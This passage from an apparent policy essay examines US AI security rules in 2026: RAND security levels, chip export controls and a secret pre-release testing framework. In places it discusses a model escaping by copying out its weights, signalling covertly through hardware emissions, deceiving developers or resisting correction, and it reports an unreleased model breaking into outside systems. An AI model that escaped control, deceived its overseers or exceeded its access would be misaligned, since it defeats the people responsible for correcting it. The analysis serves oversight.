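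Limits on outgoing data come closest to a defense that works the same way against everyone. If the weights fill one terabyte and the hardware lets out at most 10 kilobytes a second, copying them out would take more than three years, whether the sender is a spy, a bribed engineer or the model itself. RAND's experts argued heatedly about this measure. Some considered it extremely useful and cheap, while others expected it to fail and to disrupt legitimate work. The cap would also let short messages through. A model could send instructions to an outside server in a few kilobytes, and a research secret might fit in a few sentences.

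The last of the main defenses is isolation, which cuts the computers off from outside networks. The draft SL5 standard also calls for shielded racks, partly because an advanced model might vary its hardware's electromagnetic emissions to communicate covertly. Less drastic isolation has already been used in response to a model's own behavior. After an unreleased OpenAI model got into outside systems during a test in 2026, the company tightened its sandboxes (closed test environments), network access and permissions, and paused its largest planned training run of one kind, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. RAND exempted production use from full isolation because a model that serves customers has to be reachable from outside.

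Four of the five defenses thus hinder a model to some degree, which is the best evidence that security and safety coincide. A lab that adopted them only to keep out Chinese intelligence would also be harder for its own model to escape from. The overlap is greatest when the danger is that the weights will leave the lab. It is much smaller when the model stays inside, because the model, unlike a thief, already has authorized access for its work.

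### Dangers that security does not reach

None of RAND's security levels limits what a company trains, how the model behaves or what the staff let it do. A lab could meet every requirement of SL5 and still train a deceptive model, use it to develop its successor and then sell it to the public. Anthropic recommends that developers of potentially dangerous misaligned systems use internal restrictions and monitoring, which a security team could provide. But it also wants evidence about whether the models can commit sabotage unnoticed and whether they tend to deceive people, and better security cannot provide that evidence.

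According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's 2025 framework rated a model High for AI self-improvement if it was as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer. The framework required security controls for such a model. These would keep others from stealing the model but would not help if the model itself were untrustworthy. The company's later *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet its legal duties, treats security and loss of control under separate headings.

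Strict security can also get in the way of safety research. The draft SL5 standard places interpretability work inside the enclaves because it requires direct access to the weights. The standard also prohibits interactive coding there and requires all code to be tested and signed before use. A researcher who wants to try a quick idea about why a model lies would have to wait for approval. The security may be worth the delay, but it would slow down the people trying to detect misalignment.

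Outside researchers may lose more. In his August 2026 essay *Locked Down*, Leicht notes that two independent groups, Redwood Research and METR, were given the job of examining what went wrong after OpenAI's model attacked Hugging Face. He fears that intelligence agencies will take over such work and dismiss outside experts who lack a clearance. A lab can reasonably keep the design of its defenses secret, but outsiders need to know if a model has been found to deceive its users so they can check what the company claims.

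Vetting by nationality is a cruder form of exclusion. In June 2026, the export order against Anthropic's models led the company to cut off its foreign employees' access to them. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States, as of July 2023, were born or educated abroad. The estimate covers AI researchers generally, but safety teams hire from the same pool. The export rules that make labs wary of foreign biosecurity testers restrict Chinese nationals most, because the government's policy is to deny them licenses for technical data about weapons.

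The article proposes scaling checks on employees to the harm their access could cause, and judging them by their contacts and conduct. Most would need only basic screening, while the few who can move raw weights or disable safeguards would face something like a clearance investigation. This would also serve security better than a nationality rule, since citizens can be bribed too.

### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

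Graded vetting would be easier with help from the government, which already conducts background investigations. President Trump offered such help on June 5, 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to secure the most advanced AI, including against distillation. The agencies may share intelligence about threats, help vet personnel, join in red-teaming and security research, and strengthen the defenses of data centers. RAND thought SL5 would need much the same kind of assistance.

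All of this is voluntary for companies, and the memorandum does not require any lab to reach any of RAND's levels. RAND has since studied what requirements might look like, using seven American security regimes from fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. Its researchers warned that overly strict requirements could slow innovation and shut out small firms. These are the usual objections to safety regulation, and they apply equally to rules meant to stop foreign spies.

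The memorandum sets firmer requirements for the AI that the government uses. Military and intelligence agencies must ensure that their systems are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The memorandum defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behavior toward given objectives, and controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. An alignment researcher could accept both definitions. It also requires agencies to prioritize research on these qualities, so the security agencies evidently see misalignment as a problem in their own tools. But if the Pentagon rejected a model as uncontrollable, the developer could still sell it to everyone else and use it to build its next model.

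Companies come under these demands only as contractors. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), expects agencies to turn the memorandum's principles into contract requirements. Agency heads must also, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, including subcontractors. Waivers last no more than a year. This is a serious sanction for a developer with a lot of government business, but the developer can avoid it by giving up that business.

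One of those policies could make the government's systems less safe. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that American forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The military has a good reason for this, since a supplier could otherwise interfere in a war by turning a system off. But the developer is often the first to learn of a dangerous fault in its model, and under this rule it would need the government's approval before turning the model off.

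## Chip export controls

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialized chips. The American company Nvidia designs most of them, and factories in Taiwan make nearly all the advanced ones using American technology. The United States can slow another country's AI industry by controlling who may buy these chips, without testing a model or guarding a lab. It has restricted sales to China since 2022. Of the national-security measures on AI, chip controls look most like a precautionary rule, because an exporter must get permission before the sale.

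### How the controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. In October 2022 it began to require a license for sending China any chip that exceeded two limits at once, one on computing speed and one on how fast the chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia responded with versions of its best chips that exchanged data more slowly but did nearly all other work as fast, and it sold those in China. A year later BIS dropped the data-exchange limit and adopted a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

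TPP = trillions of operations per second × length in bits of the numbers processed

Total processing performance (TPP) multiplies a chip's speed in operations per second by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Chips handle short numbers faster than long ones, so this makes different formats roughly comparable. The controls cover any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. Lower limits apply to chips that pack a lot of performance into a small area, since a buyer could otherwise wire many small chips together. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) measures this "performance density" by dividing the TPP by the chip's area in square millimeters. A chip with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 is exempt only if its density is below 1.6, and one between 1,600 and 2,400 only if its density is below 3.2.

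Nvidia designed the H20 for China to fit under these limits. It performs 148 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368, just under 2,400. Its area is about 814 square millimeters, which gives a density of 2.9, just under 3.2. The H200, which Nvidia designed for the world market, performs about 990 trillion such operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800, more than three times the 4,800 limit and nearly seven times the H20's.

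| Chip | Trillion 16-bit operations per second | TPP | 4,800 limit | 21,000 ceiling (January 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,368 | Below | Below |
| Nvidia H200 | About 990 | About 15,800 | Above | Below |
| AMD MI325X | About 1,307 | About 20,900 | Above | Just below |
| Nvidia B200 | About 2,250 | About 36,000 | Above | Above |

The last column shows a newer threshold. The Bureau of Industry and Security used to review nearly all applications for China under a "presumption of denial", meaning exporters should expect a refusal. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed this to case-by-case review for chips with a TPP under 21,000 and a memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second. It names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. Since the MI325X qualifies by less than one percent, officials seem to have set the limits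 to fit products already on sale.

To get this easier review, an exporter must certify that the sale meets several conditions. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment to confirm the chips' performance. The buyer must screen its customers so that nobody on a government blacklist can use the chips remotely, and the exporter must list any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and a few other places. Total shipments of the product to China may not exceed half of what the company has shipped to customers in the United States. The exporter must also show that the sale will not delay American customers' orders.

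### The Diffusion Rule and the sales to China

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued a much broader rule. The bureau's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the Diffusion Rule, would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide, exempting close allies from most of the limits and capping other countries. It also covered some model weights. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, this control applied to closed-weight models (those whose developers keep the weights private) trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold that triggered reporting duties in Biden's AI order.

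The AI Diffusion Rule was the closest the chip rules came to safety regulation. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg described its aim as giving the best American chips and models to countries and companies willing to accept "safety and security mitigations". A buyer's conduct would have mattered as well as its nationality. But the rule controlled model weights only when a developer sent them abroad. A company could still have trained a model of any size without safety tests and sold access to it from servers at home.

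In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and allied governments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS did not formally remove the category for model weights until November 2026. So the control was still in the regulations, though unenforced, when the government issued its export order against Anthropic's models that June.

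U.S. policy on chip sales to China moved back and forth during the same period. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell even the H20 there. A technical reason was that TPP measures arithmetic, but the speed of running a large model often depends on how fast the chip reads its memory, and the H20 reads memory faster than some far more powerful chips. By July officials had agreed to grant licenses, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China. But Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to answer questions about possible backdoors in the chip and discouraged Chinese companies from buying it.

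The H200 had much the same reception. On December 8, 2025, Trump said he would allow its sale to China in exchange for a 25 percent fee, according to a legal analysis on JD Supra, and the January rule followed. On the day BIS posted that rule, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) reported that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, was already saying that China was "rejecting" the chip. Beijing did not admit any until August 2026, when it allowed in a limited number for the internet companies ByteDance and Tencent. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that US licenses allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. That requirement is hard to reconcile with the January rule, which keeps the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' facilities in other countries.

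Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related products to China in the quarter ending October 25, 2026, but said in November that it had stopped shipping them. Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the interim chief executive, Colette Kress, did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

### Remote access and chip location

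A Chinese company that cannot buy a chip may be able to rent one in Malaysia, which was legal in most cases until November 2026. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, traces the gap to a 2009 advisory opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network is not an export. The new rule requires a license if the exporter knows that the chips will go to a data center providing more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centers already above that limit have 90 days to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies there.

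Twelve million TPP equals about 760 H200s. At 40 percent of their top 16-bit speed, they would need about ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The 100,000 chips a single buyer is allowed would need about a month. The government thus licensed sales large enough for a frontier-scale training run and, within the same year, began requiring licenses for foreign rentals less than one percent as large.

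Congress wants firmer limits. The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reported that support grew that November after allegations about Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a businesswoman whom American authorities suspect of spying for China. Huang resigned that month. On December 3, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, agreed to attach three bills to the annual defense bill. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes their contents:

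- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips in the class of Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. It would also address remote access and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines.

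A trusted server can check a chip's location without a satellite receiver by sending the chip a message and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from a chip less than 1,500 kilometers away. The industry's trade association called the mandates "potentially infeasible", but Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays Representative Bill Foster's account that Nvidia's staff told him they could do it. Nvidia has since announced that it will require one type of foreign cloud company to install software that can track its chips for government audits, which makes the claim of infeasibility hard to believe.

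### Whether a compute lead buys time for safety

Some safety advocates who care little about rivalry with China have supported chip controls. Anthropic backed the controls in 2023 and 2024, when it still thought most binding rules were premature. The safety argument is that the controls limit how many developers reach the frontier, give the leading developers time to be cautious, and produce records of computing power that a future agreement could use.

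Fewer developers at the frontier should mean fewer chances for somebody to build a dangerous model carelessly, and should make a slowdown easier to negotiate. The controls seem to have held Chinese developers back. CAISI put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier in April 2026, and a shortage of chips is a plausible reason, though CAISI did not test for causes. But the controls remove only foreign competitors, so any American company with enough money can still join the frontier.

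Critics reply that a shortage of chips pushes Chinese companies toward publishing their weights. A developer without enough chips to serve customers around the world can still attract them by letting them run the model on their own computers. Once the weights are public, nobody can recall them or enforce the model's safeguards. If so, the controls lead to open models some months behind the frontier instead of a few more closed models at the frontier, which could be worse for misuse. The shortage plausibly encourages companies to publish weights, but it is hard to say how much. Meta published the weights of its Llama models while it was buying as many Nvidia chips as it could get, so companies clearly have other reasons to publish. Selling more chips to China would not necessarily make Chinese developers keep their models private, and it would help them build stronger ones.

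The second part of the argument depends on who the leading lab's closest competitor is. Suppose the best Chinese model is eight months behind the best American one, but the second-best American lab is only one month behind the first. The leading lab could spend eight months on extra testing before China caught up, but it would lose its lead to the American competitor after one month, and chip controls do not affect that gap. Anthropic gave much the same reason for dropping its promise of security against state-level thieves.

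A lead over China is therefore useful for safety mainly if the American labs slow down together, which would probably require a law. The controls cannot replace such a law, but they could make it easier to pass by weakening the objection that China would overtake a cautious America. Officials who worked hard for a lead may also be reluctant to give up part of it. BIS justified its January rule by the need to maintain American "technological superiority", and a pause for safety testing would reduce that superiority.

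The controls may also intensify the race by persuading China that it must make its own chips. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported the Chinese government's anger at the three bills in July, and James found domestic chips taking over the Chinese market. But China had made self-sufficiency in chips a goal well before 2022, so the controls probably sped up an existing policy. Relaxing them did not reverse it. China restricted imports of the H200 even when Washington was willing to sell, perhaps because a supplier that has cut off its customers once could do so again. For safety, this means the lead is temporary and American leverage over Chinese developers will shrink as they buy fewer American chips.

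An agreement to limit large training runs would need a way to check who has how many chips and what they are doing with them. Chips are easier to count than software because they are physical objects that come from very few factories. Export licensing already produces data on quantities, buyers and remote users, and location tracking would show whether the chips had stayed where the exporter said they would.

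These records would leave out the United States and China, the two countries that matter most to such an agreement. The tracking bill covers only chips sent abroad, not those in American data centers, and the duty to report large clusters there ended when Biden's order did. The American system also misses chips that Chinese companies design and make themselves, as well as smuggled ones. Huang acknowledged at a Senate hearing in December 2026 that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. A register of locations also would not show whether a chip is being used to train a new model or to run an existing one for customers. Beijing is unlikely to trust a chip that reports to Washington, after its complaints about backdoors in the H20. The controls' most useful contribution could be the technology for checking chips' locations. If engineers can make it reliable, the two governments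 could later agree to use it on both sides.

### Careful and careless developers

Under the chip export controls, a laboratory tests the speed of the chip and customer checks establish who is using it. The exporter, the laboratory and the licensing officer do not have to ask how the customer trains its models. An American company that tests its models for deception at every stage of training can buy as many Blackwell chips as it can afford, and so can an American company that does no safety testing. Two Chinese companies that differed in the same way would face the same presumption of denial.

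A blunt rule can still be a safety rule. The global cap on training that Miotti and Wasil proposed would also treat careful and careless developers alike, but it would apply to all of them, including those in the United States. The chip controls do not limit what American developers train. They may even speed up American training, because exporters have to put American orders ahead of Chinese ones. This is a serious gap in protection against misalignment, since a misaligned model is most dangerous when it is highly capable, and the most capable models are American.

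A federal agency must normally publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before the rule takes effect. The 2018 act exempts export controls from this requirement, so BIS could issue the January rule with immediate effect. Because the rule's main benefit was to national security, it was also exempt from Trump's deregulation order, which requires agencies to find ten regulations to repeal for each new one. If the same department ordered American developers to test their models for deception, it would need another legal basis and would probably face both requirements. Officials who want a binding AI rule quickly therefore have a strong incentive to present it as a security measure.

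### What the sales for revenue show

The US government restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, then agreed in August to allow them in exchange for 15 percent of the revenue. The chip had not changed, and if it was too dangerous for China to have in April, a payment to the Treasury did not make it safer. Drug companies also pay fees to the FDA, but they owe the application fee whatever the agency decides. The government receives a share of chip revenue only if it allows the sales, which gives it a financial interest in approving them.

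The H200 rule was designed partly to raise revenue. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the 2018 act forbids fees for processing a license. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains that Nvidia instead sent the chips through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 percent tariff. The text of the rule fits this account, since it grants case-by-case review only to exports from the United States, while the same chip going to the same buyer directly from Taiwan still faces a presumption of denial. The requirement for testing in an American laboratory gives a security reason for the detour, though it is hard to see why an American laboratory could not have done the testing in Taiwan. If the tariff applied to the full price, it would raise about $600 million on $2.4 billion of sales.

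Officials were open about the commercial motive. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* quotes Trump as saying the policy would "support American jobs, strengthen U.S. Manufacturing, and benefit American taxpayers". Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), later pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. When the government tightened the rules in November, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule instead of BIS, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

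There is a security argument for selling chips to China. Kessler said the sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem", and Huang argued for years against giving up the Chinese market. The argument is that Chinese developers who depend on American chips and software are easier to influence than those who have learned to do without them. A president may also want something to offer Beijing in trade talks, and Trump announced the H200 decision after a meeting with Xi Jinping. Both are reasonable aims for a government, but they show that the controls serve American advantage in general. Keeping computing power from China is only one part of that advantage, and officials will give it up for another part when they think the trade is worthwhile.

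The possibility of chip sales is a problem for anyone who supports the controls for the sake of safety, because a safety plan that needs an eight-month lead has to assume that no official will approve sales that shorten it. The AI Overwatch Act would make such sales harder by letting Congress block licenses, but its ban on Blackwell-class chips is guaranteed for only 18 months.

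## Executive Order 14409 and the undisclosed testing framework

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, covers powerful AI models in the weeks before their release, whereas chip controls restrict who can buy the hardware to train them. The order is the closest the administration has come to the pre-release testing that safety advocates wanted, though officials call the testing voluntary and have kept most of its rules secret.

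### From Mythos Preview to the June order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at breaking into software. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, the company had shown at launch that the model could find and exploit vulnerabilities without human help. Because such a model can help defenders patch vulnerabilities or help attackers exploit the same ones, a lot depends on who gets it first.

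By early May, White House officials had briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on their plans. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) relayed a report that some officials wanted the government to see new models first but not block them. The White House cyber office was working on a plan for the Pentagon to test models before federal, state and local governments used them. Other officials talked publicly about an "FDA for AI".

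Trump was about to sign a draft of the order in late May, and the White House had invited technology executives to watch. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reports that the White House canceled the ceremony after a night of lobbying by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, who had already left his post as Trump's AI adviser. Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted". Trump explained that he did not want a "blocker" to America's lead over China.

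The order the president signed in June was nearly identical to the draft. The main change was that the government would have a model for up to 30 days instead of 90. Sacks knew the administration's AI policy well, so his remark is some evidence that the draft resembled safety regulation. But the "doomers" had asked for licensing, proof of safety and a power to halt a release, and both the draft and the final order expressly declined to authorize licensing.

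### Section 3, clause by clause

Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) contains all the rules on testing. It assigns the work to the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA, and gives them 60 days to finish. The Commerce Department, whose CAISI already tested frontier models, is only one of the bodies they must consult.

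Section 3(a) requires the agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models have crossed the threshold, after consulting CISA and two White House officials. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company has no right to learn why its model qualified.

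The law firm Ropes & Gray pointed out that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the threshold, and that the public cannot comment on the criteria as it could on most federal standards. Foreign developers may also hesitate to give a model to an American spy agency. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges who meets it, so nobody outside can catch its mistakes. It proposes independent assessment by federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure buildings and do not depend on developers' money. Independent assessment would make the measurements more trustworthy, but they would still measure a model's skill at hacking.

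**3(b): the voluntary framework.** The agencies must design a framework under which a developer "would be able to" do three things:

1. Ask the government whether a model under development is covered.
2. Give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
3. Work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early in order to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

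The 30 days therefore end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. The order doesn't limit how long that gap can be. Elsewhere, it lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the operators that should get help from covered models.

Giving defenders a head start makes sense if the danger is that hackers will want the model. But if the danger is the model's own behavior, a head start could make things worse, because the first users would include banks and power companies, where a failure would do a lot of damage.

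Section 3 sets no pass mark for the tests and no consequences for bad results. It does not require developers to fix what the testers find, or penalize those that never take part.

In section 3(c), Trump stated that nothing in section 3 authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limits what officials may do on the authority of section 3, but section 5 preserves every power that agencies already have by law and gives nobody a right to enforce the order in court. So when the Commerce Department used export law ten days later to force two Anthropic models off the market, it did not violate 3(c), and Anthropic could not have relied on that clause in a lawsuit. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* therefore overstated the effect of 3(c) in concluding that the clause "slams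 the door" on an FDA for AI.

Just Security argues that Trump gave up nothing by adding the clause, because he could not lawfully have created a permit system without a statute, the order does not invoke one, and the courts would quickly have stopped him. The need for a statute protects companies against a formal requirement, but much less against an informal request, because a court has nothing to strike down if a company agrees to wait.

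### The framework finished in August

An official confirmed on August 3 that the agencies had finished the framework by the August 1 deadline but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The order had classified the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework, so policymakers expected to read it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quoted the official's reply that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

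Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On August 4 the White House went through the final version with invited companies but did not let them scan or photograph it. A month later these companies were relying on memory. Most of what the public knows comes from people whom Axios interviewed after the meetings, chiefly for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of August 4:

- A covered model is a closed-weight one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks. Neither phrase has a clear definition.
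- Open models are exempt, and nothing in the framework restricts them after release.
- During the 30-day review, the model stays in a high-security environment with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses it.
- Officials from several parts of the administration take part, with no single office in charge.
- Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to public release.

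In Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of September 9, one person described the definition as the government telling companies "you know what I mean". The definition is looser than the test in the order. "National-security risks" could include help with biological weapons, and a determined official might stretch the phrase to cover a model that deceives its developer. But a company that wanted to avoid review could read it narrowly.

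The exemption for open models is hard to reconcile with a fear of hackers, because hackers can download these models and remove the safeguards. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy calls the framework a "pre-release cooperation mechanism" that was never the right tool for Chinese models. He is probably right, since Moonshot and Alibaba are unlikely to send their models to the NSA. But that does not explain why an American company should avoid review by publishing its weights. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests that the reason is political, and that the administration seems to fear a closed AI oligopoly more than Chinese competition.

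Keeping the benchmark secret is easier to defend than keeping the procedures secret, because developers could train their models for a published test and some of the tasks might teach attackers something. It is harder to see what an adversary would gain from knowing which office a developer should call or who qualifies as a trusted partner. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" in Fortune's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). The secrecy may even weaken the program. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported worries that companies without a briefing would stay out of a process they knew little about.

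Tech Policy Press's *Five questions the US government should answer* proposes keeping the tests classified but publishing a rough screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether they are likely to face review. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that both left-wing and right-wing groups wanted the framework itself published.

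Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, asked four agencies on August 7 for the framework's text, participants and legal authority. It sued on September 1, according to Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The complaint alleged that new models were already going through the review. On September 10, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had still not released the framework.

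The first records arrived within days. Marcus (2026) described them in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* as 132 pages with nearly everything of substance blacked out. They showed little except that two senior White House technology officials took part in the discussion. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers and whether developers may share them with foreign governments. The White House had not published the framework by early December.

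### Whether the scheme is de facto licensing

When Trump signed the order, Dean Ball argued that the voluntary program would be an involuntary system of preapproval. On June 26 he wrote for the Foundation for American Innovation that events had proved him right. By then the government had forced Anthropic's models off the market and asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of companies.

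Adam Conner argues this at greater length in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He concedes that no single step created a licensing regime, but argues that together the steps let the president set the standards for a model, choose who gets it early and decide when the public may have it. In his view, the action against Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer, and OpenAI took note. He also cites a July report that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

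Ball helped write Trump's AI Action Plan, while Conner works for a think tank close to the Democrats, so their agreement is not simply partisan. Adam Thierer, who had warned of a back door to regulation under Biden, told Semafor that Trump's team seemed likely to produce something "far more arbitrary and burdensome".

Under an ordinary license, a company must apply before it sells, an official decides by a known standard, and the law punishes anyone who sells without approval. Section 3 contains none of this. In practice, a leading developer now has good reason to ask first, because it has seen what the Commerce Department can do. There is still no known standard for the decision. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, called the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" in remarks that PYMNTS relayed from Politico. Companies face the delay and uncertainty of licensing, but the public does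 not get its main benefit, which is knowing that an approved product has met a stated standard.

The evidence is limited, since Conner and Ball rely mainly on two episodes in June, before the framework existed, when officials were improvising. By September OpenAI had released Astra, its first model to reach the company's own highest level of cyber risk. Whether Astra went through the secret review is not public, but the government evidently did not prevent its release. Government consent may be fairly easy to get, but it is still not optional, since a company with a major launch at stake is unlikely to test whether officials would use export law again.

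"De facto licensing" is therefore a fair description for the few companies with closed frontier models, but not for developers of open models or the many companies whose systems are too weak to interest the government.

Senator Bernie Sanders objected that the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans". He and Ball could both be right, because a scheme can be compulsory in practice and still cover very little. The Congressional Research Service, which saw a shift from safety to security, compares covered models to sensors and lasers, which have civilian and military uses and whose export controls governments coordinate under the Wassenaar Arrangement. An official who treats a model this way wants to know who will have it and what they could do with it. The order leaves developers to deal with the separate question of whether their models behave as intended. The scheme can therefore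 amount to licensing without being safety regulation.

Conner also worries about favoritism. The administration could make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and refuse the Democrats, or hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. These cases are hypothetical, but the order has no criteria that would rule them out, and secrecy would make them hard to detect. He wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict dangerous models, with mandatory disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan wants a civilian agency in charge, "where it can be seen and questioned".

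### The order and its 2023 predecessor

Biden's Executive Order 14110 also dealt with dangerous capabilities, but it worked very differently.

| | Order 14110 (2023) | Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Published computing thresholds | Classified threshold on a test of cyber capabilities |
| Developer's duty | Report training plans and test results | None; may offer the model for up to 30 days |
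| What the government receives | Information from the company | Access to the model |
| When it starts | Before training | Before release to trusted partners |
| Publicity | Criteria public, proposed rule open to comment | Benchmark and threshold classified, framework undisclosed |
| Dangers covered | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, evasion of human control | Cyberattack |

Access to the model is more useful than a company's account of it, because government testers can find problems that the developer missed or chose not to look for. NYU Stern's center considers a government benchmark for dangerous capabilities a better basis for review than Biden's order. That is probably true for hacking, since computing power is only a rough guide to danger and an efficient developer might train a dangerous model without reaching the 2023 order's threshold. But the threshold covered every sufficiently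 large model, whatever kind of risk it posed, while a hacking test identifies only models that are good at hacking.

Conner calls the duties in Biden's order small compared with what Trump has built. That is fair when judging how much pressure a company faces as it prepares to release a model. But Biden's order did more to address misalignment, since it covered evasion of human control and applied to planned training runs.

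### Dangers other than hacking

A specialized biology model that might help someone design a pathogen would not be a covered frontier model under section 3(a) if it were useless for breaking into networks. A general model that deceived its developer would also not be covered if it were only mediocre at hacking. The looser definition in the August framework might cover either model, if officials chose to read it that way.

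This gap in the trigger matters less for the leading general models, because a model near the frontier is likely to be good at hacking as well as at most other things. The choice of tests then matters more. Section 3(b) does not confine testers to cyber tests, so they could study whether a model hides mistakes or resists correction, although the terms of access may restrict how they use it. But the order does not call for this, and the review is short. The Congressional Research Service warned that it might not be long enough to identify potential risks. A tendency that appears only rarely, or only during long tasks, would be especially easy to miss.

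The review also comes late, because officials asked for models that were almost ready for release. By then, a developer's own staff may have used a model for months. A review at that stage would not have stopped OpenAI's unreleased model from breaking into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The reported limits on employees' access might help a little if they apply to the developer's staff, but only during the review.

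Axios found in September that the framework did not include a process for companies to report such incidents publicly, and Congress had passed no law requiring them to do so. In October a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told AI companies to report incidents. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes its warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The task force's chair, Jay Clayton, is the Director of National Intelligence, so an intelligence official was asking companies to report their own models' misbehavior. This is better evidence for an overlap with safety regulation than anything in section 3.

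### The joint statement on cryptography

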